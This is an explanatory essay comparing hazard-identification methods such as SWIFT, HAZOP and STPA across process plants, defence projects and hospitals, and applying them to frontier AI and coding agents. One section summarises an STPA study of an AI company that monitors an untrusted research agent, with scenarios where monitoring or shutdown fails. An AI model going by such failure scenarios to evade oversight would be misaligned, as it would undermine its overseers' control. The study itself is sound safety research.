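| | Mid-point, with extra features | Mid-point, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
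| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Shared hazards | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including unseen hazards | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Contractor 1's share of the estimated total | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's share of the estimated total | 48% | 49% | 87.5% |

The estimated totals come from capture-recapture, as at the London clinic. The total at the end, for example, is 40 × 41 / 35, or 46.9. Caseley and colleagues call each contractor's share its "efficiency". They conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% of hazards early in a project.

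This is encouraging, but the improvement between the two comparisons is hard to interpret. Contractor 2 added eight hazards, some of which Contractor 1 may already have listed. But the combined list also shrank from 56 hazards to 46, so at least ten entries no longer counted as separate hazards. If a contractor deletes a hazard that only it had listed, the other contractor's efficiency rises even though nobody has found anything new. Some deletions were probably right, because the designs had changed.

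The second auditor may also have matched hazards more generously than the first. For example, Contractor 2 had a single entry for "human error", where Contractor 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. An auditor could count that as one match, three matches or none. Caseley and colleagues found such cases the most difficult. They didn't have both auditors match the same pair of logs, which would have shown how much the auditors differed.

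Two similar teams are also likely to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimated total too low. Some differences between the logs were surprising. Only Contractor 1 had listed excessive vibration and only Contractor 2 had listed inadequate ventilation, though neither hazard is obscure. The comparison was useful whatever the true percentage was, because the Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

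The contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified (66%). Their ratings differed by one level for seven hazards and by two levels for three. For the other two, they differed by three levels, which is the difference between negligible and catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation. For example, one contractor's design used more toxic materials than the other's, which made the same hazard worse.

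### HAZOPs of the same plant by different teams

Chemical companies sometimes run the same process at several sites, so researchers can compare existing HAZOPs. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), a conference presentation, compared the studies for two such processes. Hazards recognised at only one site were as common as hazards recognised at every site.

A rough calculation suggests how much a single team might miss. Suppose there are three sites, and each team has the same probability p of finding any hazard. The chance that exactly one team finds it is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that all three do is p³. These are equal when p is about 0.63, so each team would miss more than a third of the hazards. The same calculation for five sites gives a p of about 0.60. On the same assumptions, three teams together would miss only about 5%, which is a good reason for sites to compare notes. The estimate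 is only rough because some hazards are much more obvious than others, and "identical" plants are rarely quite identical.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better agreement. At several sites, it had different but equally expert teams carry out pairs of HAZOPs on the same unit, and found an 80% overlap. This could mean that each team found 80% of the other's hazards, which is close to the result for the two defence contractors, or that 80% of the combined list was shared, in which case each team found about 89% of the other's. The consultancy stresses that these were good HAZOPs, and that a team is much more likely to miss a scenario if the drawings or procedures are inaccurate or an expert is absent.

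Repeating a HAZOP is another way to look for omissions. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that ExxonMobil found substantially fewer medium and higher risks with each successive HAZOP of a unit, including at its refinery and petrochemical site at Fawley in southern England. Kenny's explanation is that the earlier studies had found the higher risks and the company had then reduced them.

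That is probably much of the explanation, but a drop in findings doesn't prove that few hazards remain. A team that asks the same questions about the same drawings is likely to find less each time, even if the method consistently misses some hazards. Kenny's better evidence is that, in 2017 and 2018, investigators linked only two root causes of potentially serious incidents at Fawley to the site's risk assessment and management system.

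ExxonMobil's alternative for units that have had at least two HAZOPs is a "Delta HAZOP", in which the team reviews what has changed since the last one. In one such study, the team looked at an alarm that warns of too much liquid in a tower. Overfilling a similar tower led to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The alarm had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment, often because problems with the steam supply had forced the unit to shut down and restart. The site had also reduced testing of the alarm from several times a year to once every three or four years. The team raised the risk to medium and recorded eight medium risks because the unit had eight similar towers.

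An earlier HAZOP had already identified this hazard, but it couldn't show how often the unit would restart years later. The first two Delta HAZOPs at Fawley produced about half as many comments as Kenny would have expected from a full HAZOP, but they identified more significant risks.

### A rival method that found twice as many causes

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared three HAZOPs with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). MacGregor describes PFFM both as a cross between FMEA and HAZOP and as a "cold eyes" structured what-if method. MacGregor heads an engineering firm, has promoted PFFM in print since 2004, and argues that companies should use it in all their process hazard analyses.

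Before a PFFM meeting, someone follows the flow through the drawings, imagines each component failing or an operator making a mistake, and enters these causes in the worksheet. The team then discusses the entries and adds any that are missing. DNV advises almost the opposite for SWIFT, which is to hold back the prepared questions until the team has run out of its own.

| Facility | Causes in the HAZOP | Causes in PFFM |
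|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil upgrade, without duplicates | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well, without duplicates | 67 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit, all entries | 688 | 1,470 |

The oil upgrade and the gas well had no PFFM meeting, so the comparison is between a HAZOP team's results and a worksheet that somebody filled in beforehand. The HAZOP teams found things that the worksheets lacked. At the gas well they raised forest fires, hailstorms and some missing fittings at the points where methanol enters the pipes. Nearly all the other additions depended on what operators and maintenance staff knew about the site, which is a good reason for holding a meeting.

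The delayed coking unit, which heats thick oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke, had a full review with each method. After removing the causes that appeared in both, MacGregor had 95 left from the HAZOP and 1,024 from PFFM. The paper expresses this as 9.3%, which is only the ratio between the two sets of unmatched causes. Subtracting the unmatched causes from the totals gives 446 of the 1,470 PFFM causes with a counterpart in the HAZOP, or about 30%, and 593 of the 688 HAZOP causes with a counterpart in PFFM, or 86%.

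This is still a large difference. Part of it may come from counting, since a method that goes through every valve will list many causes of the same accident. But some omissions were serious. Two of the three HAZOPs didn't consider fire. The teams also assumed that discussing the failure of each pump separately covered a power cut, although a power cut can stop several pumps at once. SWIFT's "utility failures" category would have prompted them to discuss power cuts directly.

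MacGregor calls several of these omissions "shortcutting" of the HAZOP method, which suggests that a more careful HAZOP would have avoided them. The order of the reviews may also have helped PFFM at the coking unit, because the HAZOP came first and one operator took part in both. The PFFM team didn't see the HAZOP results until it had finished most of its own review. However, MacGregor's comparison of the worksheets was not blind.

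The claimed saving in time is uncertain too. The HAZOP took 12 days, and MacGregor estimates that PFFM needed 10.1 days for the same equipment. PFFM also covered extra equipment, which took another 1.9 days. That adds up to 12 days, but the paper gives a total of 13. If 13 is right, PFFM took 11.1 days for the shared part and saved less than one day. Either way, PFFM was not as quick as SWIFT is supposed to be.

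### SWIFT and HAZOP at the same ammonia store

The European project ASSURANCE (1998–2001) came closer to a direct test of SWIFT. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which included a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. DNV took part. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, list SWIFT and HAZOP among the methods the teams used and group both as "bottom-up" methods, which start from deviations and failures of individual devices.

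All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, but beyond these their selected scenarios differed substantially in detail. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, reports that every team had some scenarios that others lacked, partly because their methods differed. The project therefore agreed on 11 scenarios for everybody to analyse in the next stage.

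So SWIFT and HAZOP both seem good enough to identify events such as a ruptured ammonia tank. But these are the easiest events to think of at an ammonia store, and the published reports don't include the number of scenarios from each method or the time each team took. The project kept its detailed comparison of the teams' hazard studies private. Even those details might not have shown how the methods compare, because no two teams used exactly the same method, so if the SWIFT team had found fewer scenarios, the reason could have been the method or the team.

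In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) gave differences in this stage only two stars out of five as a source of uncertainty in the calculated risk. Frequency estimates mattered more, and for the rupture of a truck's loading arm, the highest was 14,000 times the lowest. But they warn in a footnote against applying the two-star rating to accident prevention, because the methods have "very different ability" to identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. A land-use planner may need to know about only the few largest accidents, while the people who run the store also need to know about the small failures that lead to them.

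### Why one study's percentage cannot be subtracted from another's

The UK Ministry of Defence calls SWIFT an efficient alternative to HAZOP that provides "highly effective hazard identification". SWIFT plausibly takes less time, but there appears to be no published study that ran both methods on the same system and counted what each found, so the claim that SWIFT finds about as much as HAZOP is untested.

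It is tempting to fill the gap with figures from separate studies. SWIFT found an estimated 32% of the hazards at the London clinic, and the defence contractors found at least 85% of theirs, so HAZOP might seem to be 53 percentage points better. The percentages are shares of quite different things, however:

| Method and setting | Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP, Suokas's experiments | 89% | Hazards within HAZOP's scope that any method found |
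| HAZOP, Suokas's experiments | 71% | Hazards in accident reports |
| Four methods, Finnish plants | 55% | Contributors to past incidents, judged afterwards |
| HAZOP, checklists and experience, defence contract | 85% or more | Estimated total hazards of military equipment |
| SWIFT, London clinic | 32% | Estimated total ways the steps of a service could fail |

The defence contractors' engineers had years of experience and worked on their hazard logs throughout a project phase, whereas the SWIFT group at the clinic had two hours and had never used the method. In the defence project, Contractor 2's estimated share rose from 49% to 87.5% between the two comparisons without any change of method. A gap of that size between two separate studies could therefore come entirely from the timing of the measurement and who matched the hazards.

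Clements, who presented DuPont's structured what-if method, argued that all the common methods are "ultimately just different ways of asking 'What If' questions". If so, a fair test would change only the prompts. Several teams of similar experience could study the same drawings, half using SWIFT and half using HAZOP. People who didn't know which method had produced each list could then match the hazards across lists. The teams would also need to record when they raised each hazard, as Turner did for the North Sea platform, to show whether the HAZOP teams' extra hours produced new hazards or mostly repeated earlier ones.

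## Frontier AI developers: what reviewers say of SWIFT and what they propose instead

Nobody appears to have run such a test on an AI system either, so people who advise AI companies have had to rely on argument to choose between methods. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed established techniques for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They considered what-if analysis and SWIFT but selected neither.

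### Why Koessler and Schuett left SWIFT out

The reviewers started with the techniques in IEC 31010 and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as several million deaths, so they dropped techniques that cover only business losses or neglect unlikely disasters. They also dropped techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, and many that engineers had developed for hardware. They favoured techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine different people's views and anticipate unprecedented events. When several techniques were similar, they picked one.

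Koessler and Schuett excluded SWIFT under this last rule because they thought it similar to the fishbone method. They preferred the fishbone method because it has no predetermined guidewords and produces a diagram. They left out plain what-if analysis because people already ask "what if" implicitly when they use the fishbone method, which also adds structure. They therefore favored the fishbone method for having more structure than what-if analysis but less than SWIFT. These reasons are compatible if the fishbone method has about the right amount of structure, but neither is a finding about how many hazards each method identifies.

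In the fishbone method, a team writes an undesired event at the head of a drawing shaped like a fish's skeleton. The bones are categories of cause, such as machinery, people, environment and management. Within each category, the team keeps asking why the event might happen. If the event is an aircraft tyre failing, one cause under machinery could be mismatched tyres, which could be there because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

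These categories work much like a SWIFT prompt list. The fishbone method offers little extra freedom, because a SWIFT facilitator can also write a new list, as the UK Ministry of Defence did for ships. More importantly, a fishbone team has to name the undesired event before it starts. A SWIFT team can start from a category such as "utility failures" with no particular accident in mind, which helps when the aim is to find accidents nobody has thought of.

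Koessler and Schuett fill this gap with two other techniques. In scenario analysis, a company picks a few driving forces, such as new regulation or a technical breakthrough, combines them into possible futures and discusses the risks in each. Risk typologies and taxonomies sort known risks into categories, and an empty category may suggest a risk that nobody has listed. For example, one typology sorts global catastrophes by the system they damage, how they spread and why people fail to prevent them. Its only AI entry was weaponisation. Koessler and Schuett tried other combinations and identified another risk, the breakdown of food supplies that depended entirely on AI because people trusted machines too much.

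A company that followed all this advice would have a list of categories, a group imagining what could go wrong and a discussion of causes, which make up most of a SWIFT study but are spread over three exercises. This could take much longer than a single SWIFT study, since Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. A SWIFT team could avoid that work by using a published taxonomy as its prompt list.

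Koessler and Schuett called HAZOP and FMEA traditional hardware techniques that may be too simplistic for catastrophes with complex interactions. They didn't raise this objection to SWIFT, so their review gives reason to think it redundant for AI but not unsuitable. The objection also applies to the fishbone method, which they admit cannot represent feedback loops such as competition between companies. "Hardware technique" is also a poor description of HAZOP, because a team looking for causes of "no flow" can find an operator who shut the wrong valve as easily as a broken pump.

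In 2023 they assumed that AI companies had no routine tasks in which a mistake could lead to catastrophe, but that assumption is out of date. They advised companies to reconsider it if employees began overseeing dangerous AI systems, and within two years researchers were analysing arrangements in which an employee has that job.

### Methods made for bounded systems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 literature review, treats SWIFT more neutrally. It lists SWIFT with HAZOP, FMEA and the fishbone method as ways to identify sources of risk, and describes SWIFT as guided brainstorming that also identifies possible events and existing controls. It then argues that frontier AI can strain methods that engineers developed for "bounded, deterministic systems", which have clear limits and always respond to the same conditions in the same way. Frontier AI is complex and general-purpose,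 and its interactions are non-linear, so a small change can have a large effect.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use an electricity network to illustrate part of the problem. An assessor can draw the generators, power lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and calculate how often the whole network will fail. Nobody can easily break a modern AI model into parts like these. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say this is because developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it, so they have no complete blueprint of its logic.

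This is a serious problem for HAZOP, which needs nodes with a stated purpose. It is less serious for SWIFT, because a SWIFT team can treat a whole product as one section and ask what would happen if it gave bad advice. The word "deterministic" also fits SWIFT's origins better than its later uses. A SWIFT group listed 61 hazards at the London anticoagulation clinic, even though the clinic consisted largely of people, who don't respond the same way every time.

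SWIFT is difficult to apply to a system that isn't clearly bounded, because the team agrees at the outset what its study covers. At a petrol store, the team can get a site plan and find out who delivers the fuel. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know who will use it, because other companies adapt the model and connect it to their own tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that there is no standard way to list these dependencies, and that many harms appear only after other companies have made these changes.

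The same review describes problems that would make a SWIFT log sheet harder to complete. A petrol team can write "interlock" in the safeguards column and be fairly sure what it does, but many AI safeguards are too new to have a long record of use. Past incidents are also a weaker guide, because many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted publicity over those that were likely or severe. A checklist built from these databases would have the same bias.

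These are reasons to expect a SWIFT study of frontier AI to miss more hazards than one of a fuel transfer. The size of the difference is unknown because the review collects arguments but does not test the techniques.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the main alternative from safety engineering. It treats safety as a problem of control, so the team asks how people and machines could give the wrong commands, including when every component works. Koessler and Schuett included STPA even though IEC 31010 doesn't list it. However, they classed it as a way to analyse risks and recommended it less strongly than the fishbone method.

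The method has four steps. The ship-to-ship fuel transfer can illustrate them, though the Ministry of Defence didn't use STPA for it.

In step one, the team lists the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the fuel transfer, these could be injury, pollution and a ship without enough fuel. The team then lists the hazards, which STPA defines as system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that fuel flows into a full tank. The team reverses this to get a safety constraint, which is that fuel must never flow into a full tank.

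In step two, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. An operator on the tanker controls the pump, and the crew of the receiving ship watches the level gauge and radios the operator when to stop. The diagram shows commands in one direction and feedback in the other. It can also include managers who set the timetable and regulators who inspect the ships.

In step three, the team takes each command and asks four questions to find unsafe control actions. For the command to run the pump, the answers might be:

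| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The pump never starts and the ship sails short of fuel |
| What if somebody gives it when it is unsafe? | The pump starts while the hose is connected to the wrong tank |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The pump starts before the crew has opened the receiving valve |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The pump keeps running after the tank is full |

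In step four, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain why someone might give each unsafe command. The pump might run too long because the gauge is stuck and the crew thinks there is still room in the tank. The radio call might not get through, or each crew might think the other is watching the level.

STPA's question about duration leads directly to the overfilled tank, which the Ministry's SWIFT team considered only as a result of connecting the wrong tank. STPA also makes the team ask what each controller believes about the state of the system. That should help the team identify misdiagnoses, which Suokas and Pyy found were very hard for older methods to identify at Finnish process plants.

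### Leveson's argument and the fertiliser plant

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues for using it over methods such as HAZOP and fault tree analysis. She says these older methods assume that accidents start when a component fails or an operating condition deviates. Software seldom fails in that way, and more often does what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

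Leveson also objects that traditional methods need "a fairly detailed schematic or model of the system" before a team can use them. By then much of the design is complete, and changes are expensive. An STPA team can start when the project is only a concept. Leveson's objection is fair to HAZOP but applies less to SWIFT, since DNV's team studied the petrol delivery while it was still a sketch.

One of Leveson's examples is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when an unexpected chemical reaction produced gas. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers had intended, and this trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

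The case shows how working equipment can contribute to an accident. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have prevented this accident, because Leveson's analysis came afterwards. Everybody at the plant believed the liquid used for warming could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. An STPA team that shared the belief could have drawn an accurate control structure and still missed the reaction.

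Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP. In many of them, the HAZOP team was expert and the STPA team was new to its method, or the system was very simple. Leveson considers the most useful comparison to be a 2022 paper by Jamal and colleagues on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant.

A HAZOP team had studied the system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The team didn't notice that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever another unit, the methanator, shut down automatically, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running. An STPA team later studied the same system using only information from before the plant opened, and without knowing about the fire. They identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections. They also found problems that the HAZOP team had not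 adequately considered, such as conflicting commands from different controllers.

The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If everyone attended throughout, STPA took less than a quarter of the person-hours that HAZOP did. The STPA team also knew the plant less well, though its members could ask questions about it.

This is an impressive result for STPA, but it exaggerates the difference between the methods. The plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP had missed, so on that incident STPA could only match the HAZOP or do better. Suokas and Pyy's collection of Finnish accidents had the same bias. A fairer comparison would choose the plants before anyone knew what the HAZOPs had missed.

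### STPA applied to an AI company

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company. The company uses an AI agent that it doesn't fully trust for internal research, and monitors it with human and automated checks. Mylius listed 14 entities, including staff, teams, software and AI models, and worked out how they control one another.

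STPA can be used without a parts list because the team divides up the organisation around each AI model and leaves the model whole, as a single box in the resulting diagram. This becomes a drawback in step four, when the team asks why a controller might act unsafely. The team can interview an employee about what they believed, and it can read the variables in ordinary software. For an AI model, it has to guess or rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

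Mylius concentrated on one loss and one hazard, then developed four unsafe control actions into scenarios. They included causes of several kinds:

- Organisational: staff put off shutting the system down because the company wants the work finished, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- Technical: a software bug leaves a protective step incomplete, and nothing checks whether it worked.
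- Human: an employee who reviews the agent's work is less dependable than the designers assumed.

Mylius compared the scenarios with an existing sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case would need to address. But the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. A SWIFT team that reached "emergency operations" might well ask what would happen if nobody wanted to shut the system down.

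The study offers little guidance on finding new hazards because its 18 hazards came from a threat model that it assumed had already been prepared. It used STPA to identify ways one of those hazards could occur. Mylius suggests that loss scenarios may also reveal new areas of risk. But if an STPA team leaves a kind of harm off its first list, no later step is designed to add it. A SWIFT session could help draw up that list.

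Mylius doesn't report how long the analysis took, but cites a Google pilot as evidence that STPA can take a manageable amount of work. In the pilot, which studied the reliability of Google's services, two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If each engineer spent half of a 160-hour month on it, the pilot took about 800 hours. That is five times the discussion time Turner recorded for the North Sea HAZOP, though different kinds of systems might need different amounts of work.

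Later analyses should take less work, because a company can reuse much of the control structure for its next product. Mylius proposes that an AI company assign one or two people to a trial on a single threat, record the hours and compare the results with the risks it had already identified. The trial would be even more useful if another team spent the same number of hours on SWIFT.

### A prompt list written for AI

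Wisakanto and colleagues propose aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which resembles SWIFT more closely. It is part of a framework based on probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses to estimate how likely and how severe accidents are. An assessor works through four categories of "aspects" and considers how each could lead to harm.

An AI assistant that answers patients' messages for a clinic can show how these categories compare with DNV's ten. The questions are invented.

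| Aspect category | What it covers | A question about the clinic's assistant | Closest SWIFT category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the AI can do, such as reason or plan | What if it is so persuasive that patients stop checking doses with the pharmacist? | None |
| Domain knowledge | The specialist subjects it knows | What if its knowledge of warfarin is out of date? | Equipment or instrumentation malfunction, at a stretch |
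| Affordances | The inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act | What if it can change a dose in the record as well as read it? | None |
| Impact domains | The people, institutions or parts of nature that could suffer | What if patients who can't use it wait longer for an appointment? | Environmental release, but only for harm to nature |

Each category in the list is divided into further levels, down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and they expect assessors to add hazards relevant to the system.

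The assessor looks at each aspect in several ways. In "bottleneck analysis", the assessor imagines that one aspect has reached the highest plausible level while all the others stay the same. For the clinic, this could mean supposing that the assistant becomes far more persuasive but gains no medical knowledge. The assessor also considers harm from both competence and incompetence. In an optional further stage, the assessor looks for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together, such as poor knowledge of warfarin and the power to change a dose. This could take a long time, because twenty aspects would form 190 pairs, nearly as many as the guideword-parameter pairs for one HAZOP node.

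The distinction between competence and incompetence reveals a gap in SWIFT's usual prompt list. Most of DNV's categories name something that has gone wrong, such as an error, a malfunction or a leak. But an AI system can also cause harm by doing its task well, such as by writing a convincing letter for a fraudster. A SWIFT team with only DNV's list might not think of this until the facilitator asked whether there was anything else. The facilitator can fix this by adding a category such as "harm from correct operation".

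The two methods also differ over when people should see examples. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook gives the assessor examples of harm at each level of severity to stimulate ideas. These could narrow the assessor's thinking, which SWIFT teams try to avoid by holding back the checklist, though the assessor could leave the examples until last.

Unlike SWIFT, the framework also estimates likelihood. The assessor splits a scenario into steps, estimates the chance of each one given those before it, and multiplies these chances together. If the steps have chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the scenario has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The assessor then places it in one of nine broad bands. This helps a company compare the scenarios it has identified, but it doesn't account for scenarios that nobody thought of.

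Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for hazard identification, but the 2025 workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and the team left measuring its coverage to future studies. As with SWIFT, the headings look useful, but nobody knows what share of the hazards they lead people to find.

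### How consistently people use STPA

STPA's control structure is also a model that the team has to draw. If the team left family doctors out of the diagram, it could miss the same hazards that the two workshops at the London clinic missed. Mylius allows for this in the proposed trial by having the analysts collect details from people who know the system well.

Different people may also get different results from the same method. Human-factors researchers had participants apply STPA and two related methods on two occasions to test whether the results were consistent and accurate. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

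STPA did better in another comparison. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack and Read applied four methods to a hypothetical workplace and scored each against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate. It also had the best Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines correct and incorrect answers in one number. However, each method had only one analyst, so the STPA analyst may have been the best of the four.

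*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, another method for studying whole work systems. Individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but the validity of their results improved significantly when the researchers pooled them. This fits the evidence from the clinic and from HAZOPs of identical plants. An AI company with a fixed number of hours might therefore gain more from a second independent team than from a more elaborate method.

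None of these tests involved frontier AI. They also measured agreement with another analysis, which could itself have missed hazards, rather than with later accidents.

### What official bodies ask of AI developers

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, says that existing AI regulations and company commitments require rigorous risk identification and assessment. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one.

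The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to carry out "systemic risk modeling", according to Touzet and colleagues, who define it as tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the code directs attention to a model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and context of use. Neither account mentions a requirement to use SWIFT, HAZOP, STPA or any other named identification technique.

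The code's list of risk sources could serve as headings for a SWIFT session, and it overlaps with Wisakanto and colleagues' categories. But they complain that standards and regulatory frameworks for AI often lack systematic methods for identifying hazards, and the frameworks they discuss include the code's third draft. The US process safety rule gives employers more guidance because it lists methods and required topics.

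According to Mylius, AI companies' own safety frameworks were no more specific in 2025. The companies mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but described no systematic method. This sounds closer to plain what-if analysis than to SWIFT. Mylius recommends that companies publish the method they use. If a company also published its prompt list, outsiders could point out a missing heading, which they can't do if they know only that its experts held a workshop.

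## An AI coding agent: a what-if study of a system with no fixed parts list

Hospitals and public bodies have published more detail about their AI risk workshops than AI companies have. ETAPAS, an EU-funded project led by the Italian finance ministry, developed a way for public administrations to assess AI, robots and big data. Its members tried the method on four systems: a personnel platform for Italian civil servants, a robot that assesses how well patients walk, a Norwegian municipal chatbot called Kari, and software to detect fake news in the Greek town of Katerini.

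The method ends with a SWIFT workshop. Interoperable Europe's *Final validation workshop preparation*, a guide on a European Commission website, calls for 15 to 20 people with different backgrounds and a session of two to four hours. The team describes the system in words and diagrams, asks what-if questions, rates each risk by likelihood and severity, and proposes actions. It then decides whether the system needs a more detailed study.

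This is a much larger team than the four to eight people the UK Ministry of Defence recommends. If 20 people shared a two-hour session equally, each would have six minutes to speak. The timing is also unusual, because IEC suggests SWIFT as a first look at a system, while ETAPAS uses it last, to check that the team's risk indicators and planned actions are complete. This could work well if the participants ask their own questions before they see the list. If they have just read it, they will probably think of the same risks again. The guide gives no workshop results, so it is evidence that people recommend SWIFT for AI but not that it works.

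In the four trials, teams whose systems were at an early stage found it easier to anticipate risks, while teams with more mature systems had trouble thinking beyond their current set-up. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the difference matters for SWIFT because the method relies on operating experience, and the people who know a system best may find it hardest to imagine it behaving differently.

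Health services also use SWIFT by name to assess software, though not specifically AI. eHealth Ireland's *digital health clinical safety overview* recommends it for hazard logs, with a group that includes clinicians, administrators, technical staff and a patient. In England, the safety case for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* drew on SWIFT workshops.

### What could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist?

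Staff at Capio S:t Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, did something very close to a what-if study before AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) doesn't call the study SWIFT, but the study used a prompt list of eight kinds of risk, from patient safety to finance. Two engineering students who had not worked on the AI project asked ten employees questions such as "What could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist?" In group sessions, people wrote down their ideas before discussing them, as IEC suggests to counter the weaknesses of brainstorming.

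The six sessions lasted 30 or 40 minutes each, so the employees spent a little over five person-hours on them. The sessions and interviews with two outside experts produced a list of 87 risks. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, which left 23, and a smaller group then proposed 51 actions.

One of the 23 risks was that the remaining radiologist might overlook a radiographer's note about symptoms the patient had mentioned. With two radiologists, the second had a chance to notice it. Nobody would find this hazard by examining the algorithm, because it could arise even if the algorithm worked perfectly. The hospital planned to have radiographers flag such cases for a special list. Other risks concerned the algorithm itself, such as poor performance on women with breast implants, but staff could raise these too without knowing how it worked.

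Gerigoorian and colleagues did not compare the list with later incidents. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for another AI system in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis for artificial-intelligence driven cone beam computed*. They studied a radiotherapy machine at a hospital in Würzburg, Germany, that outlines the patient's organs on each day's scan and adapts the treatment accordingly. Before treating anyone, the hospital's team had listed 122 possible failures using FMEA, not what-if questions. In the first year, staff recorded 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments, and caught most before they did harm.

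The team had anticipated many of these problems but not all. For example, a few unintended clicks could freeze an outline that the software should have recalculated for each scan. A tumour region that fit the treatment field during planning could also no longer fit after the patient shifted slightly.

Some of the new hazards came from steps the hospital had added to the workflow as safeguards after the original analysis. Mistakes in those steps now ranked second and sixth among all possible failures. A what-if team could guard against this by asking what might go wrong with each of its recommendations.

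### Why an agent is harder to divide than a cancer detector

Some AI systems suit a part-by-part method well. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of HAZOP to software that looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue. They drew the clinical workflow and applied five guidewords to the information passing through it: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. "Omission" became a missed cancer, "commission" a false alarm and "late" a delayed result. "Early" had no practical meaning. "Incorrect" led to five hazards, such as marking only part of a tumour, bringing the total to eight.

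This worked because the software has a fixed place in the workflow and a short list of outputs, so the team could state what each output should be. They still had difficulty with the Gleason score, which grades how aggressive a cancer looks. Pathologists often disagree about it, so Jia and colleagues used "discrepant" rather than "wrong" for an AI score that differed from the pathologist's.

A coding agent, an AI model that can edit and run software, has far more possible outputs. It might change one line or 400 files, and two experienced developers could disagree about whether the change was good.

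To use a method like HAZOP on the model inside the agent, a team would need a list of parts, a purpose for each part, and some idea of what happens elsewhere when a part departs from its purpose. Although engineers can say how many layers the model has and how many numbers each contains, nobody designed layer 20 to check dates and layer 21 to write code. Researchers can sometimes discover what a piece of the network responds to, but this doesn't establish what the piece is for, and the discovery may not apply to the next version. Because layer 20 has no specified purpose, the team can't treat "no flow" through it as a deviation.

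The agent as a whole is easier to divide, because a company gives the model instructions, tools, permissions, a memory and users. Each has a purpose. For example, the company might limit the agent's permissions so that it can't alter the live product. A team can then ask what would happen if the permissions were too broad.

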